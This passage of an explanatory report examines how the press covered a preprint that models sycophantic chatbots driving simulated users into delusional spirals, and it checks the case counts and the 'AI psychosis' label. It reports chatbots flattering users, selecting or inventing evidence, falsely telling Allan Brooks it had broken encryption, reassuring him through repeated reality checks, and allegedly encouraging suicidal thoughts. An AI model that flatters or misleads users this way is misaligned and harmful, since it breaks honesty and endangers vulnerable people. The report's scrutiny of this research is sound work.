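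Gujarat Samachar described this outcome correctly, but the danger has a different cause in each model. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot misleads the user by inventing or selecting evidence to please her. In the knowledge-collapse model, the harm comes from advice good enough to replace learning, and beyond a certain point, making the AI more accurate leaves society worse off.

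## The framing through "AI psychosis" and King Lear

Reporters found both frames in the paper. Chandra and colleagues open their abstract with "AI psychosis", in quotation marks and alongside "delusional spiraling", and they mention King Lear in their last paragraph. Their introduction describes real chatbot users and cites counts of cases, deaths and lawsuits. The simulation uses none of these cases or figures, but they gave reporters real people to write about.

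The press was already using both "AI psychosis" and "delusional spiral", and the latter had appeared in a *New York Times* headline in August 2025. The paper treats the two terms as equivalent and soon drops the quotation marks around them. Two sentences into the abstract, the researchers set out to study the link between sycophancy and "AI-induced psychosis", a phrase that implies AI is the cause. Edwards went further in the essay for Blaze Media, writing that engineering chatbots away from the truth "appears to cause genuine psychosis". The Decoder kept the paper's more cautious "so-called", and IBTimes UK said that neither term is a medical diagnosis.

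### Where the counts of cases, deaths and lawsuits come from

In the paper's introduction, the researchers give three figures from other sources: almost 300 cases, at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. They credit the number of cases to the Human Line Project, a support group, and cite a 2025 *Bloomberg Businessweek* article by Ellen Huet and Rachel Metz. For the deaths and lawsuits, they cite a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill from 6 November 2025.

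Etienne Brisson, a young Canadian, founded the Human Line Project in March 2025 while a relative was in hospital. He searched Reddit for similar stories and asked people to describe their experiences in an online form. In an NPR story carried by the public radio station WAER (2026), Brisson recalled that he messaged about 25 people in the first week and got around ten responses, among which "there were six deaths or hospitalizations". The Logic, a Canadian business news site, described the same six responses as "claims" of hospitalisation or death, which is safer wording because the group was relying on what people wrote in the form.

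Later figures for the group measure different things. In January 2026, Michigan Public (2026) reported about 200 members. CBS News counted more than 300 people across two groups, one of them for friends and relatives. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* put membership at about 400, and The Logic reported that the project had helped 357 people. Friends and relatives may be members without being cases themselves, so these totals can't be used to check the paper's 300.

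Over two months, Huet and Metz also interviewed nearly 20 people who had experienced delusions or seen a loved one go through them, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Chatbot Delusions*. Their reporting was careful, but it covers only a small fraction of 300 cases.

The true number could be far higher than the support group's count, which includes only people who have been in contact with the group. Raicu reported in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so that would be about 490,000 people. But the estimate includes anyone who showed such signs while using ChatGPT, even if they were ill before they started using it, so neither figure shows how many people chatbots have made delusional.

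The paper's five wrongful-death lawsuits are probably four filed against OpenAI on the day of Hill's article and an earlier one, filed in August by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people or families sued the company in California that day, claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that four of those seven suits concerned suicide and three concerned mental health crises.

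If so, the paper's description doesn't quite fit them. It links the lawsuits to "serious cases of delusional spiraling", but the Raine family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, which is different from convincing him of something outlandish. The paper also says the suits were against "AI companies", but all five would be against OpenAI. UNC Media Hub's *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens* describes two more suits, which families of teenagers who died by suicide brought against Character.AI.

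The 14 deaths are harder to assess because the paper does not list them or report how many of the people who died had delusions. "Linked to" could mean anything from a chatbot encouraging someone to die to recent chats being found on the person's phone.

The Decoder printed all three figures and correctly wrote that the paper "cites" them. It introduced them by calling delusional spiralling "well-documented", which is too strong for a count that began with an online form. Blaze Media, IBTimes UK and Inshorts left the figures out.

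Other writers mixed background with the paper's findings by using individual stories. HRExaminer's *Mirror, Mirror, On the Wall*, an article on a human resources site, describes the simulation and then, under the heading "The Harm Is Already Happening", says that this is where the research "moves from theoretical to urgent". Its evidence is a psychiatrist's hospitalised patients and a man who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours. The MIT and University of Washington researchers did not study these cases. The article also says such cases are "no longer rare enough to be dismissed as outliers", but gives no figure for how common they are.

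### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

The paper opens with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting to use a chatbot for office work in early 2025, he came to believe that he lived in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and "increased his intake of ketamine". The word "increased" implies that he was already taking the drug, which can itself make people feel detached from reality. The Decoder's retelling also mentions the ketamine, but neither it nor the paper discusses whether the drug contributed to his belief.

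The case that spread was Allan Brooks's, and the fullest account of it is an August 2025 *New York Times* story, which the Indian newspaper site DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks was a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived on the outskirts of Toronto. In May 2025, he asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video with his son. When he suggested that physics took a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, the chatbot called the idea "incredibly insightful".

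Over the next 21 days, Brooks spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. He wrote 90,000 words and received more than a million. The chatbot, which he named Lawrence, told him that their new mathematics could break the encryption that protects global payments, and he warned security agencies. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He stopped believing in the theory after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%.

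Inshorts reduced this to one sentence about a "US-based man". It didn't name him, but the 300 hours, the maths formula and ChatGPT's role all match Brooks, who is Canadian. The sentence begins "In one case" and directly follows a sentence about what the MIT study "has found". The study had no participants, but a reader would naturally take the man for one.

Edwards told the story more fully for Blaze Media and credited it to *The New York Times*, but wrote that the man ended up "seeking psychiatric care". The *Times* reported that Brooks worried he might have an undiagnosed mental illness and started seeing a therapist, who reassured him that he did not have one. Edwards also described the *Times* story as published "prior to scientific confirmation", as though the simulation had confirmed what happened to Brooks.

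Brooks's is the best-known case of "AI psychosis", but experts disagreed about whether he had been psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the newspaper, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She pointed to his lack of food and sleep and to his cannabis use, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

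Brooks's story overlaps with the other evidence. He helped found the support group, and The Hustle reports that Brisson later hired him as the Human Line Project's first employee. According to Toronto Life, he is also suing OpenAI. Brisson told The Logic that 12 of the 19 people in the Stanford chat-log study came to the study through the project. Some of the same people could be behind the famous case, the case count, the lawsuit and the transcript study, though a reader who sees all four in the same week may take them for independent signs of a problem.

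### The dispute over the label

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, marked mainly by delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Researchers at King's College London and their colleagues examined 17 reported cases of people whose delusions had grown during chatbot use. The lead author, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the cases showed clear signs of delusions but no hallucinations, disordered thoughts or other symptoms typical of a long-term disorder such as schizophrenia. However, a news story can easily omit a symptom that a doctor would have asked about, which weakens this evidence.

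Another objection is that the term implies a cause. *Characterizing the spiral*, a June 2026 review, uses "AI-associated delusions" instead. It notes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and that most involved no structured psychiatric assessment. Without one, it is often unclear whether the person had become psychotic for the first time, had an older undiagnosed illness, or held odd beliefs that fell short of delusion.

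The label may also be too narrow. McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"*, an April 2026 article, points out that it leaves out emotional dependence and mood disorders. The article lists alternatives that researchers have proposed, including "digital adverse event", modelled on the medical term for unintended harm after a treatment, and "technological folie à deux", after the French name for a delusion that two people share. Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer who went to meet a date that ChatGPT had invented, told CBS News that she prefers the term "spirals".

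There is also a good case for the term, because delusions alone can be enough for a psychotic illness. Psychiatrists recognise delusional disorder, in which other symptoms are slight or absent. The King's College London finding therefore rules out typical schizophrenia, but not psychosis. Some patients have also had the other symptoms. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, and probably the one in the viral thread, reported treating 12 people in 2025 whose symptoms included hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities.

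Psychiatrists also need a short name for what they are seeing. Hudon (2026), in *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ in patients are emerging*, called the term "emerging shorthand" and said it was not a formal diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, adopted it for cases "induced" by AI or merely "associated" with it. That definition answers the objection about cause, although newspaper readers are unlikely to know it.

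Two case reports show why the distinction matters. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He was clearly psychotic, but his doctors attributed the episode to drugs. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians after a chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, confusion and a week without sleep, so her doctors investigated physical causes. In both cases, the chatbot may have shaped what the patient believed without causing the illness.

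Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and music into their delusions. But unlike a film, a chatbot responds to what the user has just written, and the simulation models that dependence.

The label fits the simulated user worst of all. Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. The simulated user never does this. A naive user who has just crossed the 99% threshold drops back below it after a single reassuring report, and eleven more would return her to 50/50. Her false belief comes from misleading evidence, and better evidence would correct it. Brooks's belief collapsed in a similar way once Gemini contradicted it. The model explains little about people whose beliefs survive such a contradiction.

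### A review of the news reports

Much of the debate about the label depends on press accounts. Chung, Bernier and Hudon reviewed such accounts in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, published in *JMIR Mental Health* on 30 March 2026, three days before the first dated news reports on the preprint. They searched Google News for articles in English or French that described a specific person's crisis after using a chatbot. They screened the first 100 results for each search and found 214 articles. Of these, 71 qualified, covering 36 separate cases. Two people coded each article using a fixed set of questions.

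Some details were available for only 61 articles, so the totals vary.

| What the article reported | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 35 of 61 |
| Admission to a psychiatric hospital | 12 of 61 |
| Chat logs or screenshots as the main evidence | 34 of 61 |
| Police or medical records as the main evidence | 1 of 61 |
| The AI system's behaviour as the main cause | 45 of 61 |
| A causal link described as "alleged" | 33 of 61 |
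| A causal link described as "caused" | 5 of 61 |
| Any alternative explanation | 4 of 71 |

The last row is the most damaging for the press. Most articles also said nothing definite about the person's mental health before the crisis. In an April article in Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, the review's team concluded that the media often blame AI "despite limited supporting evidence". The table gives a more mixed picture. Reporters mostly pointed to the chatbot, but more than half of the coded articles called the link "alleged" and very few said outright that the chatbot had caused the harm. Their more serious failing was leaving out other possible causes.

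Readers can learn less about delusions from the review than its subject suggests. Suicide dominates the results partly because the researchers used search phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide". Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned lawsuits, which give reporters documents to quote. The abstract also calls the 61 entries "cases", but they are articles about only 36 cases, so a single death with wide coverage counts many times.

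The articles date from September 2025 to January 2026, before the preprint appeared, so none is about the simulation. But the spring reports that used Brooks's story followed the same pattern. Inshorts, Blaze Media and HRExaminer all left out his cannabis use and the disagreement over whether he was ill, though *The New York Times* had reported both.

### King Lear

Chandra and colleagues mention Lear in a single clause. They write that literature is full of "yes-men" whose constant approval leads to catastrophe, and give the example that "Shakespeare's King Lear is flattered into madness". The Decoder built a section around that paragraph, under the heading "Flattery has always been a human problem - AI just scales it". The claim that AI "just scales" the problem is The Decoder's own conclusion. The researchers write only that flattery has always been part of social life and that their method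 might help people study it.

The clause doesn't quite match the play. In the first scene, the ageing king offers his three daughters shares of his kingdom and asks which loves him most. Goneril and Regan flatter him and get their land. Cordelia, who does love him, refuses to compete, so he disowns her, and he banishes the Earl of Kent for defending her. Once the two elder daughters have power, they stop flattering him, take away his knights and shut him out in a storm. Goneril has already turned on Lear when he first says he fears going mad, and he loses his mind during the storm.

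Lear is a better example of someone acting on a false belief than of someone going mad from one. Flattery helps cause his ruin because he believes it and gives away his power, much as the simulated user becomes certain enough to cancel a vaccination. But his madness begins after the flattery has ended, as he discovers that his elder daughters do not love him. In the simulation, the flattery never stops, and the disaster is the false belief itself.

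A speech in the fourth act gives the researchers more support. Lear says that people "flattered me like a dog", praised him as wise before he had grown a beard, and said "ay" and "no" to everything he said. He says he found them out when the thunder would not stop at his command. The speech suggests a lifetime of agreement, which would explain why he trusted the flattery in the first scene. This agreement is the play's closest parallel to the simulation's repeated feedback, but nearly all of it happened before the play begins.

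The love test is a better comparison for how developers train chatbots. Lear rewards the answers he likes and punishes the one he doesn't, much as developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Both produce flattery without anyone asking for lies. Neither the paper nor The Decoder draws this parallel.

### Yes-men, anxious friends and a prosecutor

The paper's other comparisons come from research on people. For yes-men, it cites a 1993 theory by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which employees have a reason to agree with their manager if the manager's own opinion decides how well they have done. The comparison explains where flattery comes from and why a powerful person can be wrong for years. But a manager usually has other sources of information, such as sales figures, while the simulated user has only the bot. People also know about yes-men, and a participant in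 one of the studies that Chandra and colleagues cite remarked that "you tend not to take them seriously".

Co-rumination, in which friends keep going over their problems together, comes closer to a spiral. The paper describes pairs of adolescents who repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. Each reply makes the next gloomy remark more likely, as in the simulation. But both friends get worse, whereas only the user changes in the simulation. Co-rumination also involves distress, which the simulation leaves out.

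The prosecutor in "Bayesian persuasion" illustrates why a warning may not fully protect a user. In the standard example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. This incriminates 60% of all defendants, half of them guilty and half innocent. The judge understands how the investigation works but still convicts everyone it incriminates, because each is 50% likely to be guilty.

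In this example, the judge hears one result and decides, and nothing the judge says beforehand affects the evidence. The comparison therefore leaves out the feedback loop that gives the spiral its name.

### Mirrors and improvisers

Writers outside the research team preferred mirror metaphors. Edwards compared chatbots to a mirror and then to a hall of mirrors, which produces "confusion and delusion". The McGill article, which does not discuss the simulation, compared users to Narcissus, the youth in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection. HRExaminer used the magic mirror from *Snow White*, and wrote that a language model asked who is the fairest will always name the user.

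The mirror metaphor conveys that the chatbot returns the user's own opinions, but not how much the chatbot adds. ChatGPT wrote more than eleven words for every one of Brooks's, including computer code, business plans and a false report that it had broken an encryption system. The simulated bot also supplies new evidence in every round. A single mirror leaves out repetition as well. A hall of mirrors includes it, but each reflection is fainter than the last, while the belief in a spiral gets stronger.

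HRExaminer's version works against its argument, because the mirror in *Snow White* is honest. It calls the queen the fairest only while that is true, then names Snow White. The queen turns murderous because she cannot bear the accurate answer, whereas a flattering mirror would have left her content but mistaken.

Edwards also blamed the spiral on "recursion", which the essay defines as machines improving themselves. The simulated bot in the paper follows the same rule in every round, so it never improves itself.

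Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls chatbots "improv machines" because they build on the scene so far, as an improvising actor would. Her comparison appears in neither the paper nor the reports on it, but it fits Brooks's conversation best. It explains why ChatGPT kept to the story of a great discovery and argued Brooks out of the doubts he voiced more than 50 times, whereas the simulated bot would have encouraged them.

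*The New York Times* tested the idea by giving two other chatbots, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, parts of Brooks's conversation and asking them to continue it. Both kept encouraging him, whichever point they started from. Yet Gemini had rejected the theory when Brooks described it in a fresh conversation. The weakness of Toner's comparison is that two improvising actors both know the scene is invented, and Brooks did not.

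## How the paper was reported in August 2026 and afterwards

On 26 August, six months after the preprint went online, the advertising trade site PPC Land published a long article about it. The Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo followed on 31 August, a Mexican science site on 12 September and a Taiwanese outlet on 13 October. Most of these reports explain the simulation better than the typical spring report did, though the Taiwanese one includes a claim about speed that cannot be true under the model.

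It is unclear why reporters returned to the paper in August. PPC Land gives no reason, but it mentions European transparency rules for AI that took effect on 2 August and new advertising guidelines published on 18 August, either of which could have made the subject timely for its readers. Three reports appeared within 17 days, but they have little in common apart from the paper, so a shared prompt seems doubtful. Each takes different background figures from the Human Line Project, the support group.

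### PPC Land and the advertising angle

PPC Land's headline, "Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds", is more careful than the April headlines. It states that the bot was always sycophantic, that the users were simulated and that the result came from a model. The article gives the paper's posting date in its first sentence. It also lists the settings, describes the control bot that invents claims at random, and has a section on what the model leaves out.

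The article still contains some slips. PPC Land writes that half the conversations "ended with" the user at 99% confidence in a falsehood, but the paper counts anyone who reaches 99% at any point. The subheading "Informing users helps, then stops helping" is backwards, because a warning makes the most difference when the bot flatters constantly. At a sycophancy rate of 100%, about half of naive users spiral, compared with fewer than 1.5% of warned users.

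The boldest claim is about advertising, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT on 9 February, thirteen days before the preprint appeared. PPC Land argues that validating conversations last longer and so create more room for adverts. It concedes that the model doesn't show that advertising causes sycophancy, but says the model does "establish" that what benefits advertisers and what worries clinicians are inseparable "at the mechanism level". The simulation can't establish this, because every conversation in it lasts 100 rounds, whether or not the chatbot flatters the user. The argument may be right, but it needs evidence about how real users behave.

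PPC Land's point about the European rules is better supported. The rules require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which PPC Land calls a weaker measure than the warning in the simulation. The model supports a stronger conclusion, that this disclosure would not correct the naive user's mistake. She already knows that she is talking to a bot, but she wrongly thinks it is impartial.

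The article also covers a lawsuit that Florida's attorney general filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, which centres on the sycophancy of GPT-4o. According to PPC Land, the complaint cites an analysis of Allan Brooks's chat logs by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found agreement in 86% of exchanges and flattery in 91%. The paper's sycophancy rate is a different measure, because even an impartial bot would agree some of the time. In the model, such a bot supports a user's false opinion in 40% of rounds, so 86% agreement would correspond to a sycophancy rate of about 77%. This conversion is rough, because Brooks's conversation was not a series of weak clues about a yes-or-no question.

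### Gazeta do Povo's two versions

*Estudo do MIT* (Mafra, 2026), in Gazeta do Povo, is one of the best accounts of the paper in any language. Mafra reports that the researchers posted the paper in February, before peer review, and that the conversations were simulated. Mafra also includes the two findings that most spring reports left out: users who have been warned are most at risk when the bot flatters only some of the time, and they resist a lying bot better than one that selects which true facts to present.

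Mafra explains the basic model less accurately. Mafra describes a flattering bot that chooses among true information, then presents a ban on invention as the first remedy the researchers tested. Such a ban would not affect a bot that already sticks to the truth. In the paper, the basic flattering bot can invent evidence, and the truthful one comes later. Mafra also says the bot confirms the user's "initial hunch" throughout, whereas the simulated bot supports whatever the user said last.

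After introducing the study, Mafra describes a case from *The Guardian* that the researchers do not discuss. Dennis Biesma, a Dutch technology consultant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that a ChatGPT character he had named Eva was becoming conscious. He invested €100,000 in a business based on this belief and was hospitalised. His story resembles those of Eugene Torres and Brooks, but it involves a relationship with a character as well as a false belief, and the simulation covers only belief.

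On 19 November, the newspaper published a short question-and-answer version, *Pesquisa do MIT explica psicose por inteligência artificial e riscos de chatbots* (Mafra, 2026), under the names of Mafra and its "Lab". This version still dates the paper to February, but the description that search engines and social networks can display calls the paper a "new study". The description also advertises an explanation of how chatbots can bring on "real psychotic breaks", which the researchers did not study.

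The short version also leaves out the simulated conversations and the lack of peer review. It mentions a "formal model", but a reader could easily assume that the researchers had tested people, especially as it presents a claim about what "the human brain" has difficulty doing as a result from the model. The original instead described simulated users who discount what they hear. The model includes only a simulated user who calculates perfectly.

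The newspaper may have prepared the short version almost immediately after the original report and published it eleven weeks later, in November. The web address of the picture on the page contains the date 1 September, a few hours after the original report appeared. Early preparation would also explain why the short version includes nothing from the autumn.

### A Mexican report with two different universities

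The September article on the Mexican site Investigación y Desarrollo credits the technology site Xataka as its source. Vazquez (2026), in *El peligro de usar a ChatGPT como tu terapeuta*, explains the ideal user well, as a perfectly rational reasoner with no biases or mental laziness, and describes how the researchers had this user talk to a chatbot in rounds. Vazquez also reports that some conversations move towards the truth and others towards falsehood.

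The summary under the headline names the University of Michigan as MIT's partner, while the article correctly names the University of Washington. Vazquez gives the year of the paper but not the month. The headline warns against using ChatGPT as a therapist, though the paper's example is a question about vaccines and the simulation does not involve therapy.

Vazquez gets one of the safeguards slightly wrong, writing that the researchers considered warning users that chatbots tend to invent data, when the warning was about flattery. The difference matters because a user who watches only for invented data has no defence against a bot that misleads her with true facts.

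The article ends with a claim that Israel has paid millions of dollars to have chatbots trained to favour it. Whether or not this is true, it is a different danger from the one simulated in the paper, because a propagandist wants everyone to reach the same conclusion, while the simulated bot is not programmed to favour any particular answer.

### Ten rounds in Taiwan

The headline of the Taiwanese article, carried by Yam News, calls the paper MIT's "ironclad mathematical proof". 張 dates the paper to February, names all the institutions and explains that the researchers modelled an ideal Bayesian. But 張 writes that when the chatbot's sycophancy rate reaches 0.8, a rational user is extremely likely to become 99% sure of a falsehood within 10 rounds.

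In the paper's model, a naive user who starts undecided cannot become 99% sure of the falsehood in ten rounds, because she hears one report per round and needs a lead of twelve alarming reports. For the same reason, she cannot become that sure of the truth either.

The claim would be too strong even with a longer deadline. The following figures, calculated from the model's rules, are for a naive user talking to a bot that can invent evidence and flatters 80% of the time.

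| Length of conversation | Probability of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0% |
| 12 rounds | 2.6% |
| No limit | About 44% |

The 2.6% is the chance that the first twelve reports are all alarming. The last row is an upper limit for the paper's own 100-round conversations, so fewer than half of these users ever reach the threshold.

A ten-round spiral would be possible if the user started out about 64% sure that vaccines were dangerous, or if each report multiplied her odds by 1.6 instead of 1.5. In either case, all ten reports would have to be alarming. The paper's published results use neither setting.

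The error probably comes from a chart. Chandra and colleagues plot "10 randomly-selected" simulations of a naive user with a bot whose sycophancy rate is 0.8. Both of 張's numbers appear there, but the ten refers to conversations, each lasting 100 rounds. The users the researchers describe as "rapidly" becoming confident are the ones who learn the truth. The untranslated word "discount" in a Chinese sentence about warned users weakly suggests that 張 worked from an English text, since the researchers use the same word when discussing those users. 張 could still have taken the claim from someone else's summary.

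Mafra seems to have misread the same chart, attributing its pattern to "ten thousand" conversations. The description is still broadly correct, because the researchers did run 10,000 conversations at that rate.

張's other serious mistake is to call sycophancy a "structural mathematical necessity" and not a bug that developers can fix. The researchers chose the sycophancy rate in the simulation, and spirals almost disappeared when they set it to zero. 張 also says the researchers explicitly stated that sycophancy is hard to switch off because people like it. They do observe that users reward agreeable answers, but they recommend addressing sycophancy directly.

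The background contains errors too. 張 writes that an accountant, evidently Torres, "began" taking large amounts of ketamine, but the researchers write that he "increased" his intake. 張 also reports that 90.5% of the outcomes for minors in the review of news stories by Chung, Bernier and Hudon were fatal, compared with 48.6% for adults, but these are percentages of news articles, not of people.

### ThePrint's missing date

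The Indian news site ThePrint also covered the paper, but its article can't be placed in either round of coverage. *Your AI chatbot keeps agreeing with you* (2026) appeared between 22 February, when the preprint was posted, and 17 November, when a copy of the page was saved. It calls the work "a new research paper" and does not mention February, which isn't enough to date it more closely.

ThePrint names all four authors and both universities, and says the researchers used mathematical modelling and computer simulations. It retells the stories of Torres and Brooks without presenting them as results of the simulation. It does not report the main result, that even a perfectly rational user can fall into a delusional spiral. It prints the paper's full title, which includes the phrase "Ideal Bayesians", but does not explain it. It mentions that truthful chatbots can still mislead users by choosing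 which facts to present, but leaves out the safeguard of warning users.

### What had changed since the spring

A reporter who returned to the paper in the autumn had new evidence to consider, because developers had changed their chatbots and outside researchers had tested some of the changes. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that emerges gradually. This is closer to the problem of a spiral than a test of single replies would be, because each message in a spiral may not look alarming on its own.

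The broadest independent test came from Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on 31 August, the day Mafra's first report appeared. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis, who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide. To make the tests more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support.

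In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a set of tests that the company had developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI said that most earlier tests had focused on emergencies, so less was known about ordinary conversations. It also said that more than one billion people used ChatGPT each week, which bore out the round figure of a billion users in Altman's remark about scale.

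Only 張 among these writers gave OpenAI's October figures on how its new models handle long conversations about self-harm. The most likely source is OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, six days before 張's article. The report has a section on mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the danger in the simulation has shrunk. The simulated user has doubts about a flu shot, and nothing she writes would alert a chatbot trained to recognise psychosis or suicidal thinking. By the time a real user shows such signs, the false belief may already be well established. To test the simulation's prediction, researchers would need to measure how often a new model supports an ordinary user's mistaken opinion over repeated rounds, and whether the user grows surer of it.

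Luthra's small November study gives a reason to run such tests over many rounds. Corrections had only brief effects, whether Luthra instructed models to be honest, told them that their replies had made the user more confident, or had them assess their own behaviour mid-conversation. A chatbot could therefore pass a test that ends soon after a correction and still feed a delusion later in the same conversation.

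張 deserves credit for including OpenAI's changes, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that sycophancy is mathematically inevitable. PPC Land covered recent developments in the law and the advertising market but not recent research on how people respond to flattery, such as the Stanford experiments in *Science*. Vazquez, ThePrint and the short Gazeta do Povo version mention no changes to the chatbots since the spring.

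### Compared with April

| Report | Dates the work to February | Calls it new | Makes clear that the user was simulated | Says that both safeguards help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPC Land, 26 August | Yes | No | Yes, in the headline | Yes |
| Mafra, 31 August | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vazquez, 12 September | Year only | No | Yes | Yes |
| 張, 13 October | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mafra, 19 November | Yes | In the page description | No | Warnings only |
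| ThePrint, date unknown | No | Yes | Mentions simulations | No |

PPC Land and Mafra's first report are clearly more accurate than most of the April coverage. Vazquez's article describes the model better than the typical April report, though its summary names the wrong university. 張 explains the ideal user well but makes errors as serious as any from the spring. The short Gazeta do Povo version is less accurate than the report it condenses. Inshorts similarly introduced an error when it condensed Asianet Newsable's article. ThePrint makes few mistakes, partly because it says little about the results.

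Some errors from April did not recur. All six reports name the University of Washington, which most of the spring reports left out. None is known to have conflated the paper with the Stanford study, perhaps because that study was no longer in the news. No later headline repeats Dominguez's claim that MIT had proved ChatGPT was "designed" to make people delusional. But 張's headline still uses the language of proof, as does Vazquez's summary, which says the researchers "demonstrated" the effect.

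Six reports are too few to show that coverage improved with time. Two come from the same newspaper, one is based on another site's article, and one may date from the spring. The kind of outlet may matter more than the month of publication. PPC Land and Mafra wrote long explanatory articles, while several of the April items were digests or short news stories. The Decoder also wrote at length in the spring, and its article was more accurate than most of the later ones.
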